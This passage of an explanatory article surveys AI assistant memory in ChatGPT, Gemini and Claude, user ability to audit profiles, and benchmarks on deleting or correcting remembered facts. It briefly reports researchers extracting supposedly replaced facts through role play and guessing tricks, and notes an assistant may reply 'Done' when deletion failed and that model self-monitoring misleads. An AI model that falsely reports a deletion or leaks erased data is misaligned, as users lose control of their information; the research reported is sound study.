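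They also ran a more informative test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. That makes about three doubtful entries for each person who had any. Some were false alarms, because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others went beyond the evidence. When someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That was probably right, but the user might have been choosing a present for someone else.

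Dash and colleagues also built a tool that could warn users before they send a message. They trained open models to predict what ChatGPT would store and to suggest wording that reveals less. In one training example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten messages in their tests no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user. But without that detail, ChatGPT can't tailor its advice to someone who is trying to quit.

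### From a list to a summary

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past conversations and works out what might be useful later. This let ChatGPT use a remark from an old chat even if it had never been stored as a saved memory. A picture of the settings from that period shows a switch for chat history and a button for managing saved memories, but nothing that displays the results of dreaming. Users could no longer see everything ChatGPT might use, though they could still read every saved memory.

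The June 2026 system makes dreaming the main mechanism instead of a supplement to the list. It also revises memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This helps keep the memory accurate, but a statement the user has checked may later change without the user doing anything.

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's replies made proper use of what it knew. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the results for the last two versions:

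| What the replies had to do | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall facts, such as which camera the user owns | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow preferences, such as a vegetarian diet | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Allow for the passage of time, such as the end of a trip | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The new system still failed to follow preferences in about 29% of the tests. OpenAI designed these tests, so they are better for comparing the two versions than for predicting how often an ordinary user will see an error. All three scores measure replies, not whether the memory summary matches what ChatGPT uses, so a system could improve on all three while showing users less of what it uses.

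### What a ChatGPT user sees

ChatGPT's memory summary covers subjects such as the user's work, hobbies and travel. Users can type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct it there. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT bring up the subject less often but leaves the original source in place.

According to OpenAI's help page, the summary may omit a detail because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for the summary, or comes from a source that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive information counts as unsuitable, the summary could omit the details a user would most want to check.

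A second display, called Sources, may appear under a reply. It can list an old chat, a saved memory, an instruction, a file or an email that contributed to the answer. Users can open some of these and mark them as relevant or irrelevant. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that influenced a reply.

ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search. A note about eating less meat, for example, could keep steakhouses out of the search results before ChatGPT starts comparing restaurants. Even when the user turns memory off, OpenAI reserves limited uses of personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

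Sources links a reply to the material behind it, but OpenAI describes no similar link from a sentence in the summary to the chat it came from. Dash and colleagues could trace each saved entry to a particular message because ChatGPT wrote the entry in response to that message. Dreaming combines many conversations, so there may be no single message to trace back to.

OpenAI suggests that users who want more detail than the summary provides ask ChatGPT. The model writes this answer too, and users cannot tell what it left out.

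Where OpenAI offers the option, users can return to the saved list and then turn off references to chat history, leaving only the saved entries, which they can read in full. This probably makes ChatGPT's replies less accurate, but the figures above don't show by how much, because the 2025 system already included dreaming.

### Gemini adds a summary, Claude drops one

Google began rolling out a memory summary for Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts personal details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, and includes a history of changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge could open it in a browser with a free account elsewhere.

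*How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) reports that Gemini generates a summary of what it has stored about a user on request, using both chats and connected apps. Previously, users could ask Gemini what it had stored, but its answers were inconsistent and often incomplete. The summary is available only in English. Two cats that Ellis had mentioned in an Afrikaans conversation appeared in it in English, so some users will have to check a translation of what they said. After Ellis removed the cats from the summary, Gemini could no longer give their number, but it referred to an edit about cats.

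According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), users can view, edit and delete what Gemini understands about them through a summary. Gemini also generates "personalised insights" from chats, but Google's description of the summary does not make clear whether it includes all of them.

Gemini's older list instead holds lines that users add themselves, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", and can edit one at a time, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Google still stores these instructions separately. *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google is also building a page for text and images that users explicitly asked Gemini to remember, but the page does not fully work yet. It would help users distinguish what they asked Gemini to remember from what it gathered unasked.

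Claude's memory reached all users in March 2026 as a running summary, according to Glennon in *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*. In August, Anthropic replaced the summary with a list of short files, one for each topic, which Claude updates during conversations. Anthropic promises in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that the list contains everything Claude remembers. It let users export their old memory until 9 September so they could paste back anything lost in the change.

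The promise does not cover everything Claude can use, because on paid plans Claude can also search past chats. A remark that never became a topic can therefore still influence a reply. When Claude searches past chats, citations link to the originals, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entries? | ChatGPT, in the background; users can add details | Gemini, from chats and connected apps; users can add details | Claude, during chats; users can add details |
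| Can users edit them singly? | Yes, by correcting a passage | Yes, directly or by typing a request | Yes, topic by topic |
| Does the display show provenance? | Partly, under replies | A history of changes | For searched chats, but Anthropic describes no links for topics |
| Can users keep the older design? | Yes, where OpenAI offers the saved list | Yes, as separate instructions | Only in a small number of organisations |

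The three also differ in how they handle sensitive subjects. By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics. If users allow these topics, Claude shows a notice each time it saves one, so users don't have to check the settings. Claude never saves some information, including immigration status and government ID numbers. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise replies.

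An assistant may store information that its published rules exclude. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked, yet Dash and colleagues found specially protected data in 7% of entries. Users may have requested some of those entries, but they requested few entries overall. The study covers the saved list and predates the June 2026 system, so its percentages may not apply to what ChatGPT stores now.

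### Fewer words about more data

In 2024, ChatGPT's users could read every entry in its memory. ChatGPT now shows users a summary, which condenses far more material because OpenAI sets no separate limit on how much chat history ChatGPT can reference. The summary is easier to read than years of conversations, but is a less complete record of what ChatGPT uses. Gemini has similarly added an overview of chats and connected apps to a list that users largely dictated themselves.

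ChatGPT's summary still improves on the 2025 design, which showed none of the results of dreaming. The saved lists were short enough to read in a few minutes, since participants in Dash and colleagues' study who had any entries had about 32 each.

If Anthropic's description is accurate, Claude shows that an assistant can write its own memory and still let the user read all of it. But Claude also searches past chats, so a user who has read every topic in its memory still can't predict which old conversation it will use in its next reply.

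## Can people tell whether an assistant's picture of them is right?

An editable profile protects users only if they can check it. To do that, they have to find it, understand what it is, judge whether its statements are true, notice what is missing, and predict what the assistant will do with it. Users may manage some of these tasks but not others. For example, someone may immediately spot a false entry saying they own a dog, but not realise that an entry about their "tight budget" is why every hotel the assistant suggests has shared bathrooms.

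Researchers have mostly studied how people judge whether a description of them is true, usually by showing them statements and asking whether they agree. Much of the evidence on the other tasks comes from older systems, such as tutoring software that let students inspect their own records and the pages where Google and Facebook list a person's supposed interests.

### Finding the profile

Facebook users can open a page called "Your ad preferences" and read the list of interests the company has assigned them. Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019) describes a survey that sent American users to this page and asked what they thought of it. The sample was 963 adults, according to VentureBeat, and 74% said they hadn't known the list existed.

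Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, had 138 people in the United States and 82 students in Pakistan install a browser extension that copied their interest profiles from Google, Facebook and two data companies, BlueKai and eXelate. Google and Facebook each offered a page where users could see their profile. Depending on the country and the page, 48% to 68% of participants didn't know the page existed, and 72% to 91% had never visited it. Over 90% had never heard of BlueKai, although it had a profile of every participant.

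Some people don't know that assistants have a memory. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users about ChatGPT's memory. One was "unclear if there is a memory function", and another, an AI researcher, had never used it.

Automatic saving makes this ignorance more likely. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory came from a direct command by the user, close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues found. OpenAI states in its documentation that ChatGPT may save details without being asked, but a user who has neither read this nor typed "remember this" may have no reason to look for a memory page.

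Advertising the page doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Authoring the Self*, added an editable "self-portrait" to MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and announced it with a pop-up message and a prominent button. Over eight weeks, 216 of 1,775 active users (12%) edited theirs. The paper treats the other 1,559 as having read their portrait and left it unchanged, but opening it was voluntary, so some may never have seen it.

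In most of the studies below, researchers led participants to the profile. Their results describe what people can do once they get there.

### Understanding what it is

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed "open learner models", in which tutoring software shows students what it has inferred about their skills, preferences and progress. According to *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (2024), the aim was to help students reflect on their learning and manage it themselves. *Bringing Scrutability to Adaptive Hypertext Teaching* (2000) presents ADAPT-Tutor, which let students change its model of them and see how it had adapted a document to them.

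The developers of a similar series of systems, whose main goal was a profile that students could inspect, tested whether students could use such displays. Tutor2 was an attempt to fix gaps in the original Tutor, but *How to give the user a sense of control* reports that students could not effectively scrutinise how it adapted to them. The developers therefore completely redesigned the explanations for Tutor3.

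Some people also skip explanations that would help them. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' cognitive abilities* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) cites earlier findings that students with low conscientiousness and little enjoyment of effortful thinking tended not to engage with a tutoring system's explanations, although they benefited when they did. If memory pages work the same way, the people who read a longer explanation may mostly be those who would have managed without it.

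The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had very different ideas of what an assistant's memory is. Some thought it lasted only as long as the current conversation. Others thought the company added their chats to the model's training data, and one worried that this happened "from the very beginning". A few described the assistant picking out important points and storing them separately, which is roughly how ChatGPT's saved list works. Several said they didn't know.

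These misunderstandings would affect an audit in different ways. A user who thinks memory ends with the conversation will start a new chat to clear it, and has no reason to look for a stored profile. A user who thinks everything goes into training may see no point in deleting an entry.

Individual entries can be baffling too. "Entre Rios Province", a region of Argentina, was among the ten most common Facebook interests in the study by Bashir and colleagues, whose participants came from Pakistan and the United States. A participant could easily say they had no interest in the place, but could not say what the entry was for or how it got there.

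Participants would have struggled to trace most entries from memory. Recent browsing could explain less than 9% of the interests in a typical Facebook, BlueKai or eXelate profile, while browsing and search history together could explain 45% of those in a typical Google profile. Bashir and colleagues also cite an experiment in which BlueKai produced different profiles from identical browsing histories.

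Links to the evidence help, but people can still be surprised by what an assistant infers about them. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool, the Reflective Layer, that links each inference to the user's own messages, yet 15 of the 18 participants raised concerns about how the system could have known something. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to draw it from her earlier conversations.

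### Judging whether the statements are true

People's verdicts vary widely from study to study, partly because the questions differ:

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Their whole list of Facebook categories | 59% of people called it accurate, 27% did not |
| Bashir and colleagues | 20 interests each, one at a time | Participants were strongly interested in 27% |
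| Monteiro and colleagues | About 12 inferences each from their own chats | Participants rated 77% accurate |
| Sun and colleagues | Sentences about their taste in films | Editors kept nearly two thirds about long-term likes but removed or replaced over half about dislikes |

The contrast between the two advertising studies suggests that people judge a whole list more favorably than its individual entries. However, the studies had different samples, and someone can call "cricket" accurate without being strongly interested in it. Even when Bashir and colleagues counted moderate as well as strong interest, just over half of participants found fewer than half of their entries relevant.

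Past editing did not seem to improve the profiles. In the United States, 17% of participants said they had edited their Google and Facebook interests, yet their profiles were about as relevant as those of the Pakistani participants, none of whom had edited theirs. Bashir and colleagues suggest that participants may have exaggerated how often they edited, changed very little, or received new irrelevant interests afterwards.

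In the Reflective Layer study, participants rated 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. Participants chose about half of these because they stood out, and the tool added others that it classified as most sensitive, so the 77% may not apply to everything the tool inferred. Participants rated 34 inferences inaccurate, or about two each. For example, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted into a chat as a fact about them. It also got another participant's name wrong and treated a third participant's single request as a habit.

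Participants were more interested than upset, with average ratings of 4.3 and 1.7 on a five-point scale. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Discomfort did not reliably indicate that an inference was wrong. Of the inferences that made people uncomfortable, participants rated 22 inaccurate and 15 accurate. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7 out of 5, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, whether or not they were true.

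Researchers compared 100 sets of MovieLens summaries with the data behind them and found that 98% matched. But in a later survey of 26 users who had edited their summaries, many said the original didn't reflect their tastes. One had rated films after watching them with other people, so the ratings reflected the companions' tastes as much as the user's own. A summary can match the data and still be wrong about the user, who may be the only one who knows why.

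Some corrections were very precise. When a sentence said that a user disliked films starring Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore, the user deleted only the first two names.

These results measure agreement, which is different from the ability to detect errors. Suppose a profile contains 90 true statements and 10 false ones. A careless user who approves everything agrees with 100%, and a careful user who rejects only the false ones agrees with 90%. The percentages alone don't show who did better. To find out, a researcher has to know which statements are false, and none of these studies deliberately added false statements to people's profiles.

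An assistant's picture of a user can be right even when the user disagrees with it. Users know best about facts such as whether they own a car, but not necessarily about traits such as impatience. *Say what's on your mind*, from the University of Michigan, reports that widely available AI models predicted people's personality, behaviour and daily emotions at least as accurately as the people closest to them did.

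An assistant can also be asked to check its own work. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests this by giving a model three facts about a user and asking it for a personalised response. The same model then sorts each claim in its response into one of four groups: stated in the facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype, or a fabrication. These groups would also be useful to a human auditor. According to the paper's subtitle, however, "self-monitoring misleads", so a clean report from the assistant does not replace the user's own check.

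### Why "that sounds like me" is weak evidence

People tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate when they believe the descriptions were written specifically for them. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect or the Forer effect. In 1949, the psychologist Forer gave students the same generic personality description, with statements such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) recounts that the students rated it as highly accurate and that studies in the early 1970s found similar results.

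Descriptions that supposedly come from AI can have the same effect. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) gave people fictitious predictions about their own behaviour and attributed them to AI, astrology or a personality test. Participants generally found all three kinds convincing, and rated the AI predictions about as highly as those attributed to the personality test. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which people judged an "emotion meter" for writing to be accurate, even though its output was random.

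The developer Simon Willison reports that ChatGPT credited him with a natural ability to create tools that were "technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". Its memories contained little more than the fact that he had built some open source projects. The praise may have been deserved, but ChatGPT could have said the same to almost any programmer.

Probability shows why agreement tells us so little here. Suppose a statement is equally likely to come from the user's own profile or from a stranger's. Let $a$ be the chance that the user accepts a statement from their own profile, and $b$ the chance that they accept one from the stranger's. If the user says "that's me", the chance that the statement came from their own profile is

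$$P(\text{own}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Here are two statements with invented acceptance rates:

| Statement | Accepted if own ($a$) | Accepted if a stranger's ($b$) | Chance it is the user's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You value clear explanations" | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| "You are learning Portuguese" | 95% | 5% | 95% |

Users accept both statements equally often when they come from their own profile. But nearly everyone would accept the first, so a user's agreement with it barely raises the probability that it came from their profile above the initial 50%. Agreement with the second is strong evidence that it did, because few other people would accept it.

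The effect has limits. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* also describes an experiment with personalised and non-personalised film recommendations, which suggests that Barnum-like effects have little influence on how people judge the quality of recommendations. The participants in the advertising study were also selective, showing strong interest in only about a quarter of the entries in their own profiles. Many of those entries were specific, such as "steak sauce", and so were easy to reject.

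The Barnum effect is therefore a bigger worry for statements about character than for facts or narrow interests. The Reflective Layer produced both kinds of statement. One participant said it gave him "a lens or a prism back into my own life". He may have learned something true about himself, but his reaction doesn't show that he did, because people can feel the same way about a horoscope.

### Noticing what is missing

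A profile doesn't show users what it leaves out. According to Bashir and colleagues, two outside audits found that Google appeared to infer sensitive attributes and let advertisers use them, although Google said it did not show ads based on sensitive matters such as health or religion. These attributes were missing from the page where users could review their interests. Other researchers found attributes missing from Facebook's page. In another survey, Google's page showed no age or gender for 18% to 29% of users.

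Researchers found such gaps by comparing the advertisements people received with the interests listed on the page. Ordinary users can't easily do this. ChatGPT's memory summary is also incomplete, and its readers face the same difficulty.

Users can suspect an omission only if they have some idea of what the assistant could have inferred. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 US adults could judge what a language model can infer. Each participant read four short texts written to resemble online comments. Each text allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute.

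On average, participants recognised the attribute revealed by a text in 48% of cases, compared with 40% for guessing. Only 8% of participants recognised it in all four texts, and 14% missed it every time. Location was the easiest attribute to recognise (67%) and occupation the hardest (21%). One comment said that, after the writer turned 30, "folks respected me driving them around more", from which a model could infer that the writer was a taxi driver. Frequent chatbot users did no better than other participants.

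The comparison with guessing makes participants look slightly worse than they were. Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives equal weight to recognising the revealed attribute and ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58. Since they rated the revealed attribute as likely 48% of the time, this implies that they correctly ruled out about 68% of the others, and so rated those as likely at most 32% of the time. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but still missed the revealed attribute about half the time.

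Participants then learned the answer and tried to rewrite the text to hide the attribute. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. One text revealed that its writer had an MBA. One participant succeeded by changing "MBA" to "my degree", while another removed "career-wise" but kept "MBA" and failed. Most people paraphrased, which often left the revealing detail in place.

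These were invented comments by strangers. People might do better with their own conversations because they know which facts are true. They might also do worse, since familiar details may not seem revealing.

*MemAudit* (2026) measures omissions without human participants. Its simulated users have profiles that the assistant can't see, and they reveal parts of them through requests, corrections and repeated behaviour. Researchers can then check whether the revealed information can be recovered from the assistant's memory. This shows what a memory system loses, but not whether a real person would notice. It also doesn't cover the opposite problem in the advertising studies, where a company used information it didn't display.

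### Predicting what the assistant will do

A user who sees "prefers budget travel" in their profile still has to work out whether it will affect hotel suggestions, restaurant suggestions, or neither. Few studies test this directly, but experiments with social media controls show that people can struggle to connect a setting with its effects.

*The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The researchers compared the controls to placebos. When a feed didn't behave as expected, users often blamed themselves, even when the controls worked at random.

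Hsu and colleagues tested the effect again with a sample of 762 adults designed to represent the US population. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, others had a fake slider that selected them at random, and the rest had a different control or none. Providing a slider raised satisfaction by only about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study. A smaller follow-up with regular Twitter users also found only a small effect.

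The newer study is larger and more representative, so the effect on satisfaction is probably small. For auditing, it matters more that participants showed no sign of knowing whether their slider worked. Using the fake slider multiplied the odds of feeling in control by an estimated 1.5, and using the real one by 1.3. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this isn't evidence that the fake slider felt better. Participants also had only a minute to find out whether the slider worked, and about 70% of those with a slider never touched it.

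Satisfaction with an edited profile can also mislead, as in the weights-to-words experiments, and so can heavier use of a site. On MovieLens, people who edited their portrait a single time viewed 226% more films than those who never did, after an adjustment for earlier activity. But the portraits didn't affect the site's recommendations, so better recommendations can't explain the difference. Editing may have renewed people's interest in the site, or people whose interest was already growing may have been more likely to edit.

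A display can sometimes help people explain an assistant's behaviour. Some users of the dashboard for a chatbot's activations linked an odd answer to a wrong guess on the screen, but only after seeing the answer. Nobody asked them to predict the answer beforehand, which is harder.

### A test with known answers

Researchers could measure these abilities by mixing in statements from someone else's profile. *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024) includes a small version of this test, in which 23 learners chose between their own profile and its opposite. Fourteen chose correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing.

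With so few learners, the test could easily have missed a real ability. The result is compatible with a true success rate from about 39% to 80%. If each learner had made ten independent choices with the same success rate, the result would have been clearly better than guessing. The learners had also just read texts that might have influenced their choice, so a better test would ask about the profile before showing the texts.

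A fuller experiment on an AI assistant could work like this:

1. *Record the truth.* Before seeing any profile, participants list facts about themselves and answer questions about their preferences.
2. *Alter the profile.* Researchers take the profile that the assistant wrote and add statements from a stranger of similar age, occupation and location. They also change details in some true entries, turn a few single requests into habits, and remove several important facts.
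3. *Ask for a check.* Participants mark each statement as right, wrong or unsure, and write down what is missing.
4. *Ask for predictions.* Participants see a new request and two possible replies, one written with the profile and one without it, and say which reply used the profile. A comparison group makes the same choice without seeing the profile.

The stranger has to be similar to the participant because almost anyone could reject a profile that puts them in the wrong country. Researchers would also need to count how often people reject true statements, since a participant who rejects everything will catch every planted error. People may guess the right reply from common sense, so a comparison group has to make predictions without seeing the profile. The profile helps only if the people who see it predict replies better than that group.

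A study could leave some participants to find the profile on their own and send others a link to it. Comparing the two groups would show how many errors go uncorrected because people never open the profile, and how many because they read it and miss the errors.

### What people have been shown able to do

| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Find the profile | Most people had never visited the advertising pages. Even with a pop-up message, only 12% of active MovieLens users edited their portrait. |
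| Understand it | Some people describe an assistant's memory roughly correctly, but others have serious misconceptions. Students could not effectively scrutinise Tutor2. |
| Judge its statements | People have caught concrete errors, such as a wrong name. The studies don't measure how many errors they miss, and agreement with vague statements means little. |
| Notice omissions | People recognised about half of what short texts revealed about a stranger. The studies did not test whether they notice gaps in their own profile. |
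| Predict behaviour | A few people have explained an answer after seeing it. The studies did not test whether a profile helps people predict one. |

A user with ten minutes to check a profile would do best to start with names, dates, places and habits that the assistant may have inferred from a single request. People have caught mistakes in such entries and can often check them against memory. For an entry such as "You are a thoughtful problem-solver", the user could ask whether a colleague would accept it just as readily as a description of themselves.

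## When a user corrects the record, does the assistant change?

Suppose the user who was leaning towards eating less meat has dropped the idea. They find the old entry on the memory page and tell the assistant, "I've stopped cutting down on meat. Please forget that." To change its dinner suggestions, the system has to treat the message as an instruction about its memory and find everything it stored about the old plan. It then has to update those entries and any conclusions it drew from them, and use the updated memory the next time the user asks about dinner. The assistant can reply "Done" even if any of these steps fails.

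### Understanding the request

The user's message contains two different requests. "I've stopped" means the assistant should replace the old fact with a new one, that the user eats meat. "Forget that" means it should delete the old fact and keep no record of whether the user eats meat. This user probably wants the replacement, but someone who regrets mentioning a diagnosis wants it deleted.

Many memory systems can't act on a user's request to forget or replace something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems with 135 such requests across 50 invented conversations. The simplest system, which stores every message and searches them later, stored the request as one more message. Another condenses each stretch of conversation into notes and never edits them, so a request can affect only the notes on the stretch where it occurs.

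A request to forget a fact can even strengthen the memory of it, because "forget that I live in Paris" also states where the user lives. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gave a small OpenAI model facts about fictional authors and kept the whole conversation in its prompt. The model correctly answered 89% of questions about 40 of these facts before requests to delete them and 95% afterward, possibly because the requests had repeated the facts shortly before the questions.

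### Finding the entries

A system usually looks for entries to delete by comparing their wording with the request. This would find the original remark about meat but might miss a message about cancelling an order with the butcher.

In a harder case from *MemCut* (2026), a user asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. No single message contains this information, but the assistant can infer it from four facts, each of which appears in two messages. Deleting both messages for any one fact would prevent the inference. The messages containing these facts ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity to the request. When the system considered the top 20, it found and deleted two of them, but they contained different facts, so the assistant could still infer the secret. It deleted both messages for a fact only when it considered the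 top 50.

Deleting messages more broadly risks removing facts the user wants to keep. Ohrimenko tested this with 20 invented people by deleting every message above a similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the model could still answer 9% of questions about deleted facts, and its accuracy on facts the users wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. At 0.1, it forgot nearly everything it was supposed to, but answered only 26% of questions about the facts users wanted to keep. Xie and colleagues saw similar damage when one system deleted a user's street address without being asked.

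### Updating copies and conclusions

Even if the system finds the remark about meat, it may have already used that remark elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, describes an interface that lets users delete an entry they can see but leaves any summaries and embeddings made from it. Suppose the assistant used the remark to write a weekly meal plan, then used the plan to write a shopping list. If the user deletes the remark, the shopping list still contains lentils instead of meat, and a language model can infer the same preference from it.

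Ohrimenko's remedy is a system called DeLLM, which records the messages that the model had in its prompt when it wrote each reply. If the user deletes a message $m$, the system also deletes every reply that used $m$, every reply that used those replies, and so on:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m)=\{m\}\cup\bigcup_{m':\,m\in \mathrm{context}(m')}\mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

Here $\mathrm{context}(m')$ is the set of messages in the prompt for reply $m'$. In the example, $\mathrm{Dep}$ of the remark contains the remark, the meal plan and the shopping list. An ordinary chatbot has the whole conversation in its prompt, so this rule would delete every reply after the remark. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five relevant earlier messages for each reply. This lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points on one set of conversations, but raised it by 2 to 21 points on another with longer messages.

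DeLLM worked well on 100 invented people who each deleted one fact. Without it, two ordinary models with memory still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about the deleted facts. With it, both answered 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% they reached by guessing without memory, and they kept the other facts. But the requests specified exactly which statement to delete, which made the search easy. DeLLM also doesn't track links between a user's own messages, so it could miss a separate remark that hints at a deleted fact, such as one about joining a vegetarian cooking class.

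Someone who has only changed their diet may still want the meal plan, so deleting everything that depends on the remark would be excessive. Ohrimenko suggests showing users what the system is about to delete, and rebuilding summaries from the messages that remain. For a changed preference, rebuilding the summary with the new fact seems the better default.

### Asking the same question twice

An assistant that never learned a fact will appear to have forgotten it. In HEAMS, a set of tests that researchers at the Canadian institute Mila and at Mozilla published in November 2026, the assistant therefore answers every question both before and after the user's request. It passes a deletion test only if it gives the fact correctly the first time and withholds it the second time. An assistant with no memory passed none of the deletion tests under this rule, but would have passed 94% of them without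 the first question.

Each of the 100 scenarios contains a chain of facts that depend on one another. The user changes one fact and asks the assistant to forget another. The editing questions cover facts that depend on the changed one. In the running example, the assistant would be asked what the user is cooking on Friday and would have to give the new answer without mentioning the old one as a possibility.

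Goel and colleagues also tested whether users could find out what the system had stored by asking it. In 320 scenarios, a language model judged whether the assistant's account was complete, gave sources and dates, and avoided invented or unrelated details.

| System | What it stores | Facts erased | Edits carried out | Account of what it stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | Recent conversation, word for word | 0% | 0.61% | 84% |
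| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 0% | 2.44% | 81% |
| HippoRAG 2 | Passages linked in a graph | 0% | 3.66% | 82% |
| Letta | Notes that a model edits, plus an archive | 19% | 3.66% | 66% |
| MilaMem | Messages word for word, plus a raw log | 47% | 3.05% | 83% |

Assistants can learn a new fact, despite the very low scores for edits. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, every system gave the new value in at least 62% of replacement requests with the two stronger language models, one of which was also the model in HEAMS. But Xie and colleagues asked for the changed fact itself, while Goel and colleagues asked about its consequences and marked hedged answers wrong. Together, the results suggest that an assistant may correctly say that a user eats meat again and still plan a week of vegetarian meals.

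The systems also kept old values after users replaced them. Xie and colleagues tried to extract replaced facts with role play, yes-or-no guesses and other tricks, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of these attempts. Across all kinds of request, the best system fully passed only 2 out of 135 (1.5%). To pass, it had to resist every trick, keep the user's other facts and still be able to learn similar ones. That standard is stricter than necessary for a user who only wants different dinners, but it is reasonable for someone trying to remove a diagnosis.

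HEAMS scores are limited evidence about commercial products, for several reasons. All the requests went through conversation, and the software that connected each memory system to the tests left out some of that system's delete functions. For example, Mem0 can delete a record by its identification number, but the assistant couldn't use this function in the tests. Goel and colleagues used one language model as the assistant and ran each test once. The assistant also saved its answers to the "before" questions, so the test created an extra copy of each fact for the system to find and delete.

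MilaMem's 47% calls for particular caution. Goel and colleagues built MilaMem themselves and developed it using some of the same kinds of test. It deleted 58% of facts about software projects but only 36% of facts about personal life. Even when a deletion succeeds, MilaMem only hides the record from search and keeps it in the raw log.

The scores for the assistants' accounts include partial credit. The best system met every criterion in only 58% of scenarios, and Letta in 35%. An assistant may still have the old entry even if its answer to "What do you remember about my diet?" doesn't mention meat.

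### Deleting something in ChatGPT

In ChatGPT, the user has to remove the saved remark about meat and the chat it came from separately. OpenAI's help page describes what each control does:

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
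| Deletes a chat | The conversation goes | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information shown in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to it | Past conversations that used its content |

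To remove the remark completely, the user would have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other chat that mentions it, including archived ones. They would also have to check the memory summary, their files and any connected apps. If they turn memory off but keep their chats, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats when they turn memory back on, so the remark could return months later.

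Ohrimenko gives examples of this failure from three products. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Microsoft's Copilot did the same, even though the user had also removed the fact from its saved memories. In Gemini, the user deleted their own messages about living in Paris, but the replies still revealed the city. These are single conversations, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

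The instruction "Don't mention this again" suppresses a belief without erasing it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to come up, from deletion, which changes what remains stored or recoverable. Suppression suits a user who has gone back to eating meat, and a dated note saying "Ate less meat until November" may serve them better than an empty record. Without the note, an assistant that later finds an old shopping list with lentils on it might infer the old diet again. But suppression is inadequate for a secret, because the information still exists and another search could find it.

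### When the belief is in the weights

Training doesn't give the remark an address inside a neural network. Each training example adjusts a large share of the network's weights by a small amount:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here $\ell$ measures the model's error on the example, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The next example adjusts many of the same weights, by amounts that depend on where the previous step left them. After millions of steps, no single weight represents "eats less meat". Subtracting the original adjustment wouldn't undo its effect, because every later step would have been slightly different without it.

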